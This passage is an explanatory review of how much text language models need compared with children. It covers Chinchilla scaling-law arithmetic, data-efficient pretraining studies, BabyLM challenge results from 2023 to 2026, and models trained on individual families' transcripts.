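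Patel was not persuaded. In his June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he writes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while a pretrained model still needs examples from hundreds of experts for each skill and may attempt a single practice problem thousands of times. This is a good objection to the evolutionary explanation, because none of our ancestors wrote software and evolution cannot have given us the skill. People must inherit a good general way of learning, which the models lack according to the word-count argument.

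But his evidence, like the word counts, shows how much data companies use, not how little would be enough to train a model. At least one experiment with mathematics (below) suggests that the usual amount is more than necessary.

### What a larger model could save

Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If one synapse is roughly equivalent to one parameter, the brain is about 20 times the size of a leading model. Larger models predict text better when trained on the same amount of data, so perhaps a model as large as a brain would need no more words than a person does.

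A formula for how models improve with size and data allows a rough check. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted it in 2022, and researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after the model from the same project:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
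- N is the number of parameters. A and α are constants that determine how much loss comes from the model's limited size and how quickly that part shrinks as N grows.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B and β do the same for limited data.

Suppose a developer has split a fixed budget of computation between size and data in the best way, and then someone offers unlimited size for free. The saving in data follows in five steps:

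1. Training takes about 6ND operations, so at a fixed budget any percentage increase in N requires a matching percentage cut in D.
2. At the best split, a tiny shift in either direction gains as much from one term as it loses on the other. This happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
3. The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the loss above E is (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
4. With unlimited parameters the size term vanishes. A model trained on a smaller number of tokens, D′, then has a loss above E of B/D′^β.
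5. Setting the two losses equal gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

The original fit had α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so a model of unlimited size would reduce the text needed by a factor of 1.82 to the power of 3.57, or about 8.5. Patel reaches the same conclusion, rounding the factor to ten. A brain-sized model, 20 times larger than one at the best split, would reduce it by a factor of about 4.5. The data gap between an average five-year-old and Llama 3.1 is a factor of about 330,000, which unlimited model size would reduce to nearly 40,000.

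The saving can be larger for models that developers keep small so that they are cheap to run. The best split is around 20 training tokens per parameter, but some small models train on 2,000 per parameter. By the same formula, a model of unlimited size could reach the same loss as one of these small models with about 300 times less text, which is still far short of 330,000 times less. Part of the gap for small models therefore comes from the developers' choice to use more data instead of more parameters.

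### How far to trust the formula

The factor of 8.5 depends on the exponents, but not enough for brain size to explain the gap. If both exponents were 0.24, the reduction in data would be 18-fold, and both would have to fall to 0.1 for a thousandfold reduction.

A more serious doubt concerns the form of the Chinchilla law. It adds separate terms for model size and data, which implies that extra text helps a small model as much as a large one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* by training models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on between 100 million and 400 million unique tokens. Larger models lost more from having less text, and the Chinchilla law's typical error was more than three times that of a formula in which size and data interact. In these experiments, making a model larger helped least when text was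 scarcest, so the law may overstate how far size can replace data.

These are small models, however, and different fits give very different results outside the measured range. Xu and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of about 0.3 for a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text. Three fits by a Stanford group, using text from the same web collection, put it between 1.89 and 1.96. Some of the difference may come from how each group measures loss, but with estimates this far apart, such formulas can't give a reliable prediction for a model the size of a brain.

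All of these laws also describe one kind of network trained in one way. A brain that learns differently need not follow them, and nobody knows how many parameters a synapse corresponds to. But the calculation does make it unlikely that today's methods would reach human sample efficiency just by using bigger models.

### Buying data efficiency with computation

Developers can also use computation to get more out of the same text, most simply by repeating it. According to earlier work cited in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), training for up to four epochs, or full passes through a dataset, is nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text, but the benefit of further repetition fades quickly.

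*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) examines how well a model could do with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computation. That is about 150 million words, which is within the range estimated for a person's exposure by adulthood. With standard methods, too many passes through the text or too many parameters made the models worse, because they memorised their training text instead of learning patterns that also hold elsewhere. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

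Two changes helped a great deal. One was to increase weight decay, a constant pull on the model's weights towards zero that discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it larger models always did better. The other was to train several models from different random starting points and average their predictions. Averaging five models of 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models, each of unlimited size, raises that factor to 5.17. Multiplying this by the 8.5 from the Chinchilla law would count the gain from unlimited size twice.

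Later work has added smaller gains. Xu and colleagues had the model make its usual predictions a second time with random input words hidden. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had another model write 32 new versions of each document. Joining the versions into one long document helped more, and inserting explanations of how each part of the original leads to the next helped more still.

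| Method | Saving in text | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | 2.29 times (extrapolated) | Standard training |
| Strong weight decay, five models averaged (same study) | 3.75 times | Standard training |
| Unlimited models of unlimited size (same study) | 5.17 times (extrapolated) | Standard training |
| Hiding random words (Xu and colleagues) | About 1.3 times (extrapolated) | Strong weight decay |
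| Rewritten documents (Kim and colleagues, 2026) | 1.48 times | Strong weight decay |
| Rewritten documents, joined (same study) | 1.64 times | Strong weight decay |
| Inserted explanations (same study) | 1.80 times | Strong weight decay |

In the last three rows, a version of Llama 3.1 wrote the new material, so the student may have benefited indirectly from far more text than its own 200 million tokens. The researchers argue that this isn't the whole explanation. They hope a model could eventually rewrite its own training text, but they did not test that from scratch.

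The largest reduction in data came from teaching a pretrained model a new skill. In the 2025 study, Kim and colleagues gave a Llama model extra training in mathematics. By repeating 4 billion tokens and averaging eight copies of the model, they slightly beat the usual method with all 73 billion, and they put the reduction at 17.5 times. This weakens Patel's point about new skills, since most of the usual mathematics data turned out to be unnecessary. Even so, 4 billion tokens is about 20 times all the language Patel estimates a person takes in by adulthood.

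Nobody has shown that the savings from averaging, hidden words and inserted explanations multiply together. If they did, they would reduce the text needed by a factor of about 12, or roughly one order of magnitude. The 2025 study predicts that its own savings would stay about the same with more text, but tested this only up to 1.6 billion tokens. The models are still weak. Xu and colleagues' best model, trained on 100 million different tokens, answered 39% of easy school science questions correctly, when guessing would get 25%. On yes-or-no questions about a short passage, it scored 55%, only slightly better than chance.

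## What models learn from a child's number of words: the BabyLM results

The BabyLM competition, held yearly since 2023, tests language models trained on no more words than a child hears. The organisers fix the amount of text and let the teams change almost everything else. The competition tests grammar and knowledge separately, which matters because a model that does badly on science questions may still have learned English. The results therefore bear directly on the second step of the word-count argument, that a language model needs vastly more text than a child does to become fluent.

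### The rules and the corpus

The Strict track allows 100 million words of training text, and the Strict-Small track 10 million. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) base the larger limit on Gilkerson's recordings, from which they take a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12, and round up. They describe 10 million words as the input of a child's first two to five years, though at Frank's average rate a child would hear that many in about 18 months.

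At first the limits applied only to the size of the text, so teams could train on it as many times as they liked. In 2025 the organisers also capped the total number of words a model could train on, counting repetitions, at 100 million in Strict-Small and 1 billion in the other tracks. A team that uses its full allowance of text can therefore go through it ten times. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, give two reasons for the cap: hundreds of repetitions are implausible for a child, and in 2024 they had favoured teams with more computing power.

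The organisers also supply a corpus. Teams in the text-only tracks had to use it in 2023, but in 2024 and 2025 they could assemble their own text within the same limits. The table lists the contents of the 100-million-word version, in millions of words.

| Source | 2023 | 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with young children (CHILDES) | 4.2 | 29 |
| Other conversations | 9.3 | 9 |
| Subtitles | 41.5 | 20 |
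| Children's books | 8.8 | 26 |
| Other books | 9.5 | none |
| Wikipedia | 10.1 | none |
| Wikipedia in simple English | 14.7 | 15 |

Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, report that the revision raised the share of material meant for children from 39% to 70%. Most of that increase came from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations that includes the children's own speech. The share of transcribed speech rose only from 55% to 58%.

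### The tests

BLiMP, the main test of grammar, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differs from it as little as possible, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, and it doesn't have to explain the mistake or write anything. Guessing would score 50%.

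People do not score 100% either. The usual human figure comes from 20 paid participants who judged 335 pairs each, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Individual participants gave the intended answer about 89% of the time, and their combined answers reached 96%, which Bazin and colleagues think may be the fairer target.

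EWoK, which the organisers added in 2024, tests basic knowledge of the world. An item about space might describe a piano in front of Ali, who then turns left. The model should assign a higher probability to the piano now being on Ali's right than on Ali's left. Both versions are grammatical and use nearly the same words, so a model can't identify the correct one from grammar alone.

GLUE is a collection of older tests of understanding, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing or whether one follows from the other. The small models could not do these tasks from a prompt alone, so the evaluators fine-tuned each model, which means they trained it further on labelled examples of each task. A GLUE score therefore reflects this extra training as well as the 100 million words.

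The 2023 round also tested which kind of rule a model tends to infer. In one task, the model learns to classify sentences by training on examples such as "The big dog barked" (yes) and "A dog barked" (no). These examples fit two rules, because the first sentence contains both an adjective and the word "the", and the second contains neither. The evaluators then present "A big dog barked" and "The dog barked" to see which rule the model learned. A score of 1 means it always follows the grammatical rule, about adjectives, and −1 means it always follows the superficial one, about the word "the". Chomsky's poverty-of-the-stimulus argument concerns a similar choice, between a rule about structure and a rule about word order.

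### 2023: matching Llama 2 on grammar

The first round drew 31 papers and 162 models. One design, ELC-BERT, won both text-only tracks. It is based on BERT, a model Google released in 2018. BERT learns to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides, whereas a model like ChatGPT predicts each word from the words before it. Researchers at the University of Oslo combined several known improvements to BERT in LTG-BERT, a version for small datasets. ELC-BERT modifies LTG-BERT so that each layer receives a weighted sum of the outputs of all the layers before it.

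The organisers compared the entries with Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. It had trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 1.5 trillion words, which is 15,000 times the Strict limit. ELC-BERT scored 85% on BLiMP and Llama 2 scored 84%. On a supplementary grammar test about questions and dialogue, ELC-BERT scored 77% and Llama 2 scored 75%. Llama 2 led on GLUE by 84 to 78, and its real lead in understanding is probably larger, because ELC-BERT was fine-tuned while Llama 2 was only given examples of each task in its context.

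On the test of whether models favour grammatical or superficial rules, ELC-BERT averaged 0.47 and Llama 2 averaged 0.26. ELC-BERT's score is interesting because earlier work had found that models of this general type needed more than a billion words before they favoured grammatical rules at all. But Bazin and colleagues call ELC-BERT's tendency to favour grammatical rules weak, and say that most entries favoured superficial ones, including the version of ELC-BERT trained on 10 million words. Warstadt and colleagues list a positive average for that version, 0.29, so the two accounts don't quite agree.

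ELC-BERT learned its grammar from about as many words of text as a child hears, but its training repeated that text for more than 450 epochs in the Strict track and more than 2,000 in Strict-Small. The Strict version went through some 45 billion words in all, which a child hearing speech at Frank's average rate would take about 6,700 years to hear.

Thirteen of the 31 teams tried a curriculum, which means ordering the training text, usually from easy to hard. They sorted it by sentence length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how hard it was to predict with another model. Most of these attempts brought no consistent improvement. One team tested a wide range of curricula against careful controls and found none that consistently helped. Adults speak simply to small children, and Frank lists this among the possible reasons why children learn from so few words. Given the BabyLM results,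 if hearing simple language first helps children, it probably does so in a way that reordering a text file does not reproduce.

### 2024: two kinds of prediction in one model

The 2024 winner in both text-only tracks, GPT-BERT, combined next-word prediction with filling in hidden words. The two tasks normally require different outputs. At any position, a model like GPT outputs its guess for the word that comes next, while BERT outputs its guess for the hidden word at that same position. The designers, Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, reconciled them as follows:

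1. They made two copies of the training text. In one copy they hid some of the words, and they left the other whole.
2. For the copy with hidden words, they moved each answer back by one position, so that the network guesses a hidden word at the position just before it.
3. The network now always guesses the word in the next position. In the whole copy it can use only the words before that one, and in the other copy it can also use the words after it.
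4. They drew each batch of training examples from one copy or the other. A mixture of one part next-word prediction to seven parts hidden words worked well across the tests.

One likely reason that predicting hidden words works well is that training can hide different words on each pass, so the same sentence becomes a new exercise. Another team trained its model to predict hidden words for a long stretch, with a few epochs of next-word prediction before and after. This model scored lower than GPT-BERT, but both beat the organisers' baselines, the reference models they train for comparison.

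The table compares GPT-BERT with the models from 2023 and with two of those baselines. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Words of training text | BLiMP | GLUE | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 1.5 trillion | 84 | 84 | |
| ELC-BERT (2023) | 100 million | 85 | 78 | |
| ELC-BERT (2023) | 10 million | 80 | 74 | |
| GPT-BERT (2024) | 100 million | 86.1 | 81.5 | 58.4 |
| GPT-BERT (2024) | 10 million | 81.2 | 76.5 | 54.6 |
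| LTG-BERT, baseline (2024) | 100 million | 69.2 | 68.4 | 51.9 |
| Flamingo, baseline with images (2024) | 100 million | 70.9 | 69.5 | 52.7 |

Scores from different years are only roughly comparable. For example, Mueller and colleagues say that one Strict-Small model beat their Llama comparison on BLiMP in 2024, but the best Strict-Small score that year was below Llama 2's 2023 score of 84%.

The LTG-BERT baseline scored 16 points lower on BLiMP than ELC-BERT, a model from the same family trained on the same number of words. The organisers had trouble keeping the baseline's training stable. A difference that large between related models means that the number of words is a poor predictor of how much grammar a model will learn from them.

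Teams with more computing power tended to do better. Mueller and colleagues also compared the approaches statistically and found that new training tasks, new network designs and specially assembled text were associated with higher scores. Curricula again didn't seem to help, and attempts to build in linguistic biases were associated with scores about seven points lower. A follower of Chomsky might have hoped for the opposite, but only a few teams tried building in such biases, and they may have chosen the wrong ones.

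The second round also had a multimodal track. The organisers provided 2.9 million images with 50 million words of captions, plus 50 million words of ordinary text. If seeing things reduces the number of words a learner needs, these models should have had an advantage. Three teams entered, and none beat the baselines overall, so the organisers awarded no prize. One entry beat the best baseline on BLiMP, and another did so on matching pictures to descriptions such as "dirt on top of a lightbulb".

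The baselines show little benefit from pictures. Flamingo, which had pictures, scored less than two points higher than the text-only LTG-BERT on BLiMP and less than one point higher on EWoK. The two networks also differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. Mueller and colleagues suggest that models given both text and pictures often find shortcuts that use only one of them. They also cite work in which pictures sped up learning at first, but the advantage faded with further training.

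### 2025: a limit on repetition

Under the new cap, the organisers retrained GPT-BERT for ten epochs and used it as the baseline. They also began to score each model on how closely it resembled people. For instance, they checked whether the words a model rated as unlikely were the ones that slow readers down, and whether it learned words in roughly the same order as children. The next table gives the average of this human-likeness score and the score on ordinary language tasks.

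| Track | Best competition entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 36.6 | 43.5 |
| Strict-Small | 42.3 | 37.4 |
| Interaction | 37.6 | 37.3 |
| Multimodal | 19.9 | 31.1 |

No Strict entry reached the average of even the weakest GPT-BERT baseline, which was 40.8. The entry with the best score on language tasks, Simple Diffusion, learned to restore text with varying amounts hidden. It scored 58.4 on those tasks, while the best GPT-BERT baseline scored 63.0. (The abstract of Charpentier and colleagues in the ACL Anthology, an online archive, credits Strict entries with beating the best earlier methods. The paper's scores show such gains in Strict-Small and Interaction instead.)

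In Strict-Small, the best language-task score came from a model whose training hid the words it predicted poorly more often than those it predicted well. It scored 58.3, only one point above the best baseline. A different model had the highest average, largely because it learned words in an order unusually close to children's. That average was higher than any Strict entry's, even though the model had a tenth of the text, so the average is a poor measure of how much of the language a model has learned.

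On BLiMP, some entries in the Strict and Interaction tracks scored about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All the entries scored below Llama and people on GLUE, and their EWoK scores were close to chance.

The Interaction track tested another of Frank's explanations, that children learn by taking part in conversation. A larger model could teach the student model by correcting or scoring its sentences, as long as the student received no more than 100 million words in total. In the winning entry, the student wrote endings to stories and the teacher, a version of Llama, scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. After less than a million words of this practice, the student was noticeably better at keeping a story coherent and tracking what was in it. But its overall average was barely above the baseline and below that of the GPT-BERT models, which had trained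 on text without a teacher. The teacher had also trained on trillions of words, far more than any parent has read.

The multimodal track received one entry, a model designed to run on small devices. It scored 19.9, compared with 29.9 and 31.1 for the two baselines, and did far worse than both on the vision tests. A model in a workshop paper by Ganescu and colleagues, which learned how much to rely on the picture for each word, did outperform the baselines. So models can get more out of the pictures, though few teams have tried.

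### Early results from 2026

The fourth round is part of a workshop at the EMNLP conference in Budapest this autumn. BabyLM Challenge's *Sample-efficient pretraining on a developmentally plausible corpus* sets out the rules, which add a multilingual track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Pictures and teachers no longer have separate tracks, but teams can use them in the Strict and Strict-Small tracks. Training is still limited to ten epochs.

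*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard was 80.75% on 6 May 2026. That is five points below GPT-BERT's score from 2024, when teams could repeat their text without limit. The 2026 score was an early standing, so the new cap on repetition may not explain the whole difference. The same paper describes a model trained only on French, within the limit of 100 million words, that scored 85.97% on a similar test in Quebec French. The test items are different, but the score suggests that learning grammar from this much text is not unique to English.

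*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the English tests for the new round, including the English part of Global PIQA, which the organisers announced shortly before the deadline. Global PIQA is a set of questions about everyday physical common sense. The addition is welcome because EWoK has been the main test of what these models know about the world.

### How much grammar the models learned

The Wellesley essay claims that the technique behind language models cannot learn a language from only millions of tokens. For the grammar that BLiMP covers, this is mostly wrong. GPT-BERT scored 81% after training on 10 million words, and only five points higher after training on 100 million. Llama 2 was trained on 15,000 times as much text as that and did no better, so most of its training text was not necessary for learning ordinary syntax.

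But choosing the better of two sentences is easier than producing good ones. BLiMP also concentrates on constructions that appear in any large sample of English, whereas Chomsky's argument depends on sentences that children rarely hear. Bazin and colleagues compared models on several tests of these rarer constructions, and the models did much worse.

One test of grammar is forming a question from a statement with two auxiliary verbs, such as "The boy who is smiling can sing". A rule based on word order moves the first auxiliary to the front, which gives the ungrammatical "Is the boy who smiling can sing?" The correct rule, based on sentence structure, moves the auxiliary of the main clause and gives "Can the boy who is smiling sing?" Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of network on about 10 million words from CHILDES, and neither learned to follow the structural rule. In a later study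 by Yang and colleagues, GPT-2 models scored barely above chance on question formation, and increasing their training text from 10 million to 50 million words did not help.

Lan and colleagues tested questions such as "Which report did you file without reading?", where one phrase at the front is the object of both verbs. Networks trained on 10 million words from CHILDES again did little better than guessing. A GPT-2 model trained on the same amount of text scored 65% on a wider set of constructions from the debate about Chomsky's argument.

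Children form questions correctly long before they have heard 100 million words. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children's syntax is close to an adult's by the age of five, after about 50 million words. At Frank's average rate, they would have heard only 34 million by then. Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM has not refuted Chomsky. They add that it hasn't proved him right either, because the failure of current networks does not show that every network without inborn grammar must fail.

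The models that failed these harder tests were GPT-2 and similarly plain networks, not the designs that win the competition. Trained on 100 million words of the BabyLM corpus, GPT-2 scores 75% on BLiMP, 11 points below GPT-BERT. None of the studies that Bazin and colleagues compare gave GPT-BERT the harder tests. The evidence so far is that a general-purpose network can learn common grammar from a child's number of words, but that the kinds tested don't learn the rarer structural rules.

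### What the models did not learn

The best EWoK score in 2024 was 58.4%, and most entries scored close to 50%. Many teams had first reported scores of 60 to 70%, probably because the scoring software gave the same answer whenever a model assigned both versions the same probability. Most of the scores fell once the software broke these ties at random.

The same model can therefore score 86% on grammar and 58% on simple facts about objects, space and people. LeCun would expect this gap in a model that gets as many words as a child but none of the child's experience. The gap also matches Tenenbaum's distinction between knowing a language's rules and being able to use the language to reason about the world.

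Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations that do not involve the senses. The corpus may not contain the knowledge that EWoK tests, or current networks may learn linguistic patterns more readily than relations between things. A larger corpus might state the missing facts many times, so a failure at 100 million words does not show whether no text conveys this knowledge or text conveys it only occasionally.

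Some of the failure on EWoK may also come from the test itself. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats EWoK as a secondary measure because its results appear noisier than BLiMP's. In 2025, one team reported that its model improved by about 20% on EWoK when it split words into meaningful parts, such as stems and endings, instead of the usual statistically chosen fragments. This change gives the model no new experience of the world, so if the result holds up, some of the failure is due to how these models process text.

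The picture results give LeCun's explanation little support so far. Adding 2.9 million images left Flamingo at 52.7% on EWoK. Children born blind learn a great deal about objects and space without pictures, so sight may not be the sense that matters most. No BabyLM entry has been able to handle objects or move around them. We would expect low scores if the senses supply the rest of a child's knowledge, but the scores are not evidence that adding senses to a model would supply it.

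Some other abilities that the models lack have no obvious connection with the senses. In 2025, Askari and colleagues tested whether BabyLM models could recognise violations of Grice's maxims, the principles that speakers should be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the listener needs. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million, but fell well short of children. They had most trouble judging whether a speaker had given enough information. Children presumably learn this more by talking to people who want something or don't understand than by looking at things.

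Some evidence supports that explanation. Another team fine-tuned models on exchanges between children and their carers, training each model to favour appropriate replies over inappropriate ones. The models became better at choosing appropriate replies, but their BLiMP and EWoK scores stayed the same.

The organisers had hoped to replace fine-tuning on GLUE with a few examples in the prompt, but Charpentier and colleagues concluded that models trained on this little data could not reliably learn from such examples. They cite earlier work on induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Learning from context depends on these heads, which develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

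Even the lower figure is about 1.9 billion words, nearly five times what Frank's avid reader has encountered by the age of 20. Amodei said that a trained model learns quickly from context, much as a person does. Models trained by the usual methods seem to develop that ability only after seeing more text than a person ever gets. This supports the argument from word counts better than the grammar scores do, because picking up a new task from a few examples is close to what people mean by learning efficiently.

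### How childlike the training is

The early BabyLM corpus contained a good deal of adult writing, and some teams chose training data even less like what a child hears. GPT-BERT's training data combined equal parts of the BabyLM corpus, educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by another language model. Bazin and colleagues calculated that only about 19% of this mix was transcribed speech and 10% was speech to children. The 2025 winner for language tasks in Strict-Small used no speech to children. Text from a large language model may also pass on some of what that model learned from trillions of words, which weakens the claim that GPT-BERT learned from 100 million words.

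The choice of text may not matter much for BLiMP. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of CHILDES and on the same amount of Wikipedia got equal scores, so the grammar results don't seem to depend on adult prose. Bazin and colleagues find the equal scores suspicious, because the kind of language ought to make a difference if these networks learned as children do. However, GPT-2 did learn more about the rarer constructions from a corpus made to resemble children's input than from Wikipedia.

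Even with a perfect transcript of a childhood, a model would have an easier task than the child in one respect. Written text comes divided into words, with punctuation marking where sentences end, while a baby has to find the words in a continuous stream of sound. In 2024, Goriely and colleagues trained models on text converted into strings of speech sounds. The models improved at tasks about sounds, such as recognising plausible invented words, but did worse than ordinary models on the standard tests. This is still far from learning from recordings, because the sounds were already separated.

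Repetition still gives models an advantage over children under the new rules. Ten passes over 100 million words give a model a billion words in total and repeat each sentence exactly, which rarely happens to a child. The organisers have argued that people also revisit their experiences in memory, and Warstadt and colleagues cite research on how the brain replays recent events. Bazin and colleagues reply that this assumes a lot about how children learn grammar. Replay may well strengthen a memory, but nobody has shown that it is equivalent to hearing every sentence ten times.

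The most successful models also learn by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. People hear words in order and have to make sense of each before the next arrives. GPT-2, which processes words in order, is more like a listener but learns less well. In the 2023 round, Steuer and colleagues also found that doing better on the competition's tests did not make a model better at predicting how people process sentences.

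Several features of the tests make it hard to compare models fairly with children. The human scores come from adults, and people can judge a sentence ungrammatical without seeing a corrected version beside it, as Bazin and colleagues note. BLiMP gives the model both versions, which in that respect makes its task easier than everyday grammatical judgement is for a person. But toddlers aren't expected to work through thousands of sentence pairs, as models are. Frank's warning that researchers give models harder tasks than they give children applies to only some of these tests.

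The images are the part of the training least like a child's experience. There are 2.9 million of them, and a child seeing one picture a second would see that many in about 800 hours, or ten weeks of waking life. The images are also unconnected photographs with captions, so they don't show the same cup from another angle or as it falls. In 2025 the organisers had to distribute processed versions of the images rather than the originals, and they accept Ganescu and colleagues' point that this may have held the models back. The failure of the multimodal entries is therefore weak evidence against the idea that sight helps children learn language. A better test would use what a child sees at the moment someone speaks, which researchers can now record with a camera on the child's head.

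## Models trained on recordings of individual children

BabyLM's training text comes from many books, films and conversations, while a young child hears most of its language in one home. Researchers can imitate the child's experience more closely by training models on recordings of families. Transcripts give a model the words that particular children heard, and pictures and sound also let researchers test the prediction that a model with an extra sense should need fewer words.

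### Transcripts from family homes

BabyView is the largest collection of video from cameras worn on young children's heads. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) used its transcripts from 20 English-speaking families, with children between six months and three years old. The 20 transcripts range from about 1,000 to about 725,000 tokens and total 2.8 million. Even if every token were a whole word, an average child would hear as many words as the longest transcript contains in about six weeks, by Frank's estimate.

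The researchers trained one model on each family's transcript, several on mixtures of families, and one on all the data. They used GPT-2 and GPT-BERT, the design that won BabyLM in 2024, with two sizes of each (30 million to 124 million parameters) and five random starting points. They tested grammar with Zorro, which is like BLiMP but has a simpler vocabulary, and removed every test item containing a word that never appears in the transcripts. The table gives the percentages for the larger version of each model. Guessing would score 50%.

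| Training text | Tokens | Grammar, GPT-2 | Grammar, GPT-BERT | World knowledge (EWoK), GPT-2 | World knowledge (EWoK), GPT-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family (average of 20) | 142,000 | 55.2 | 57.8 | 50.2 | 50.1 |
| Family with most text | 726,000 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 50.1 | 50.3 |
| Twenty families, same total | 734,000 | 56.6 | 59.9 | 50.3 | 50.1 |
| Twenty families, all text | 2,842,000 | 67.1 | 67.0 | 50.1 | 50.0 |

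The models' grammar improved with more text, but their world knowledge did not. A third test compared the models' ratings of how similar pairs of words are with people's ratings. The correlation rose from about 0.05 with one family's data to about 0.16 with data from all 20 families, which is still very weak.

Feng and colleagues suggest that talk at home may not contain enough about the wider world. They also trained the models on up to 200 million words of invented conversations between adults and children, written by GPT-4, and scores rose steadily on all the tests, including EWoK. So the flat scores on real transcripts don't show that words cannot convey facts about the wider world. But the invented conversations may have contained some of GPT-4's own knowledge, a problem that may also affect GPT-BERT's competition training text.

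Models trained on similar amounts of text from different families scored several points apart on grammar. Some of that difference must be noise. One family's transcript has only 3,457 tokens, less than half an hour of continuous talk, yet the larger GPT-BERT trained on it scored 61.8%, higher than the same model trained on the longest transcript. GPT-2 trained on the same short transcript scored 52.9%. The researchers tested whether 175 features of the transcripts, such as how predictable neighbouring words are and how much the child speaks, could explain the differences. These features predicted the grammar scores of the smaller GPT-2 fairly well, but for both sizes of GPT-BERT they did worse than guessing the average.

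A follow-up, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, 2026), compares families more carefully. Feng and Frank had 4.67 million words from a newer release of BabyView and took exactly 100,000 from each of 16 children, about as many as an average child hears in five days. For each child, they trained nine small GPT-2 models on different samples and from different starting points.

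All 16 children's models predicted new speech from their own home better than speech from other homes, by an average of 0.77 bits a word. The models had mostly learned each family's vocabulary. About 95% of the advantage came from words absent from a model's training data, although these made up only 6% of the words in the test. Many are probably names and household terms, and some are transcription errors. A much simpler program, which counts sequences of up to five words, gave largely the same results as GPT-2 for which homes resemble one another.

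Models trained on different children's recordings did almost equally well on grammar when the amount of text was equal. The differences between children were small compared with the variation across samples and training runs. Drawing 100,000 words from 18 children instead of one made the models better at predicting speech from the whole group, but didn't clearly improve their grammar. With 250,000 words, the grammar results were mixed. One household's conversation seems to be about as good a source of grammar as another's, at least for a small GPT-2.

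A program that counts word sequences predicted new speech better than GPT-2 until the training text reached between 800,000 and 1.6 million words. With better training settings, GPT-2 overtook the program at between 400,000 and 800,000 words, roughly what an average child hears in three to six weeks. The original settings never came out best in 20 comparisons, so the main results probably understate what even this kind of network could learn.

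### Learning that speeds up

In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank finds that a word heard at age two teaches a child far more than the same word heard at one. A count of the words a child hears doesn't capture this difference, because it gives every word equal weight.

He used checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. The data cover 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, in five collections (three in American English, one in Norwegian and one in Japanese), with at least three checklists for each child. His model builds on an older idea in which each word is a bucket. Every time the child hears the word, a drop falls into its bucket, and when the bucket is full the child can say the word. Frank lets the drops grow as the child gets older. In his model, the child's ability at a given age is

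θ = ξ + κ log(t/a₀) + log H

- θ is the child's ability to learn words.
- ξ is the child's baseline efficiency, which differs between children.
- t is the child's age in months, and a₀ is a reference age of 18 months.
- H is the number of waking hours in a month, which Frank sets at 365.
- κ (kappa) determines how quickly ability grows with age, and also differs between children.

Each word has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the child says the word is e^(θ−δ) / (1 + e^(θ−δ)), so the odds of saying it grow in proportion to t^κ. If κ is 1, each additional bit of speech the child hears raises the odds by the same amount, and hearing twice as much speech doubles them. If κ is greater than 1, speech heard later raises the odds by more.

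Frank's estimates of κ range from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five collections. Suppose an 18-month-old has a 5% chance of saying a particular word. By age two, the child has lived a third longer. If κ is 1, the odds rise by a third and the chance reaches only 7%. If κ is 10.6, the odds rise 21-fold and the chance reaches 53%. The model with constant drops fitted the checklists much worse and predicted that children would not say many common early words until adolescence.

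Frank then estimated the same exponent for GPT-2 models trained on 24 million words of transcribed conversation with children, close to his estimate of what a three-year-old has heard. A model gets better at predicting each word as it trains, along an S-shaped curve whose steepness can be converted into the same units as κ. The values clustered around 1. These models had gone through the text several times, so he also trained 180 separate models on between 500,000 words and the full 24 million. Their learning didn't accelerate either. Each doubling of the text removed about a fifth of the remaining avoidable error, regardless of the starting amount.

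This makes the child look less efficient at first than the word-count argument implies. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Dividing a model's total words by a child's total hides this improvement. Frank's result still supports the argument's third step, that the child has some learning capacity that the model lacks. It also gives a clearer idea of what to look for, namely a learner that gets better at learning while receiving only a child's amount of language.

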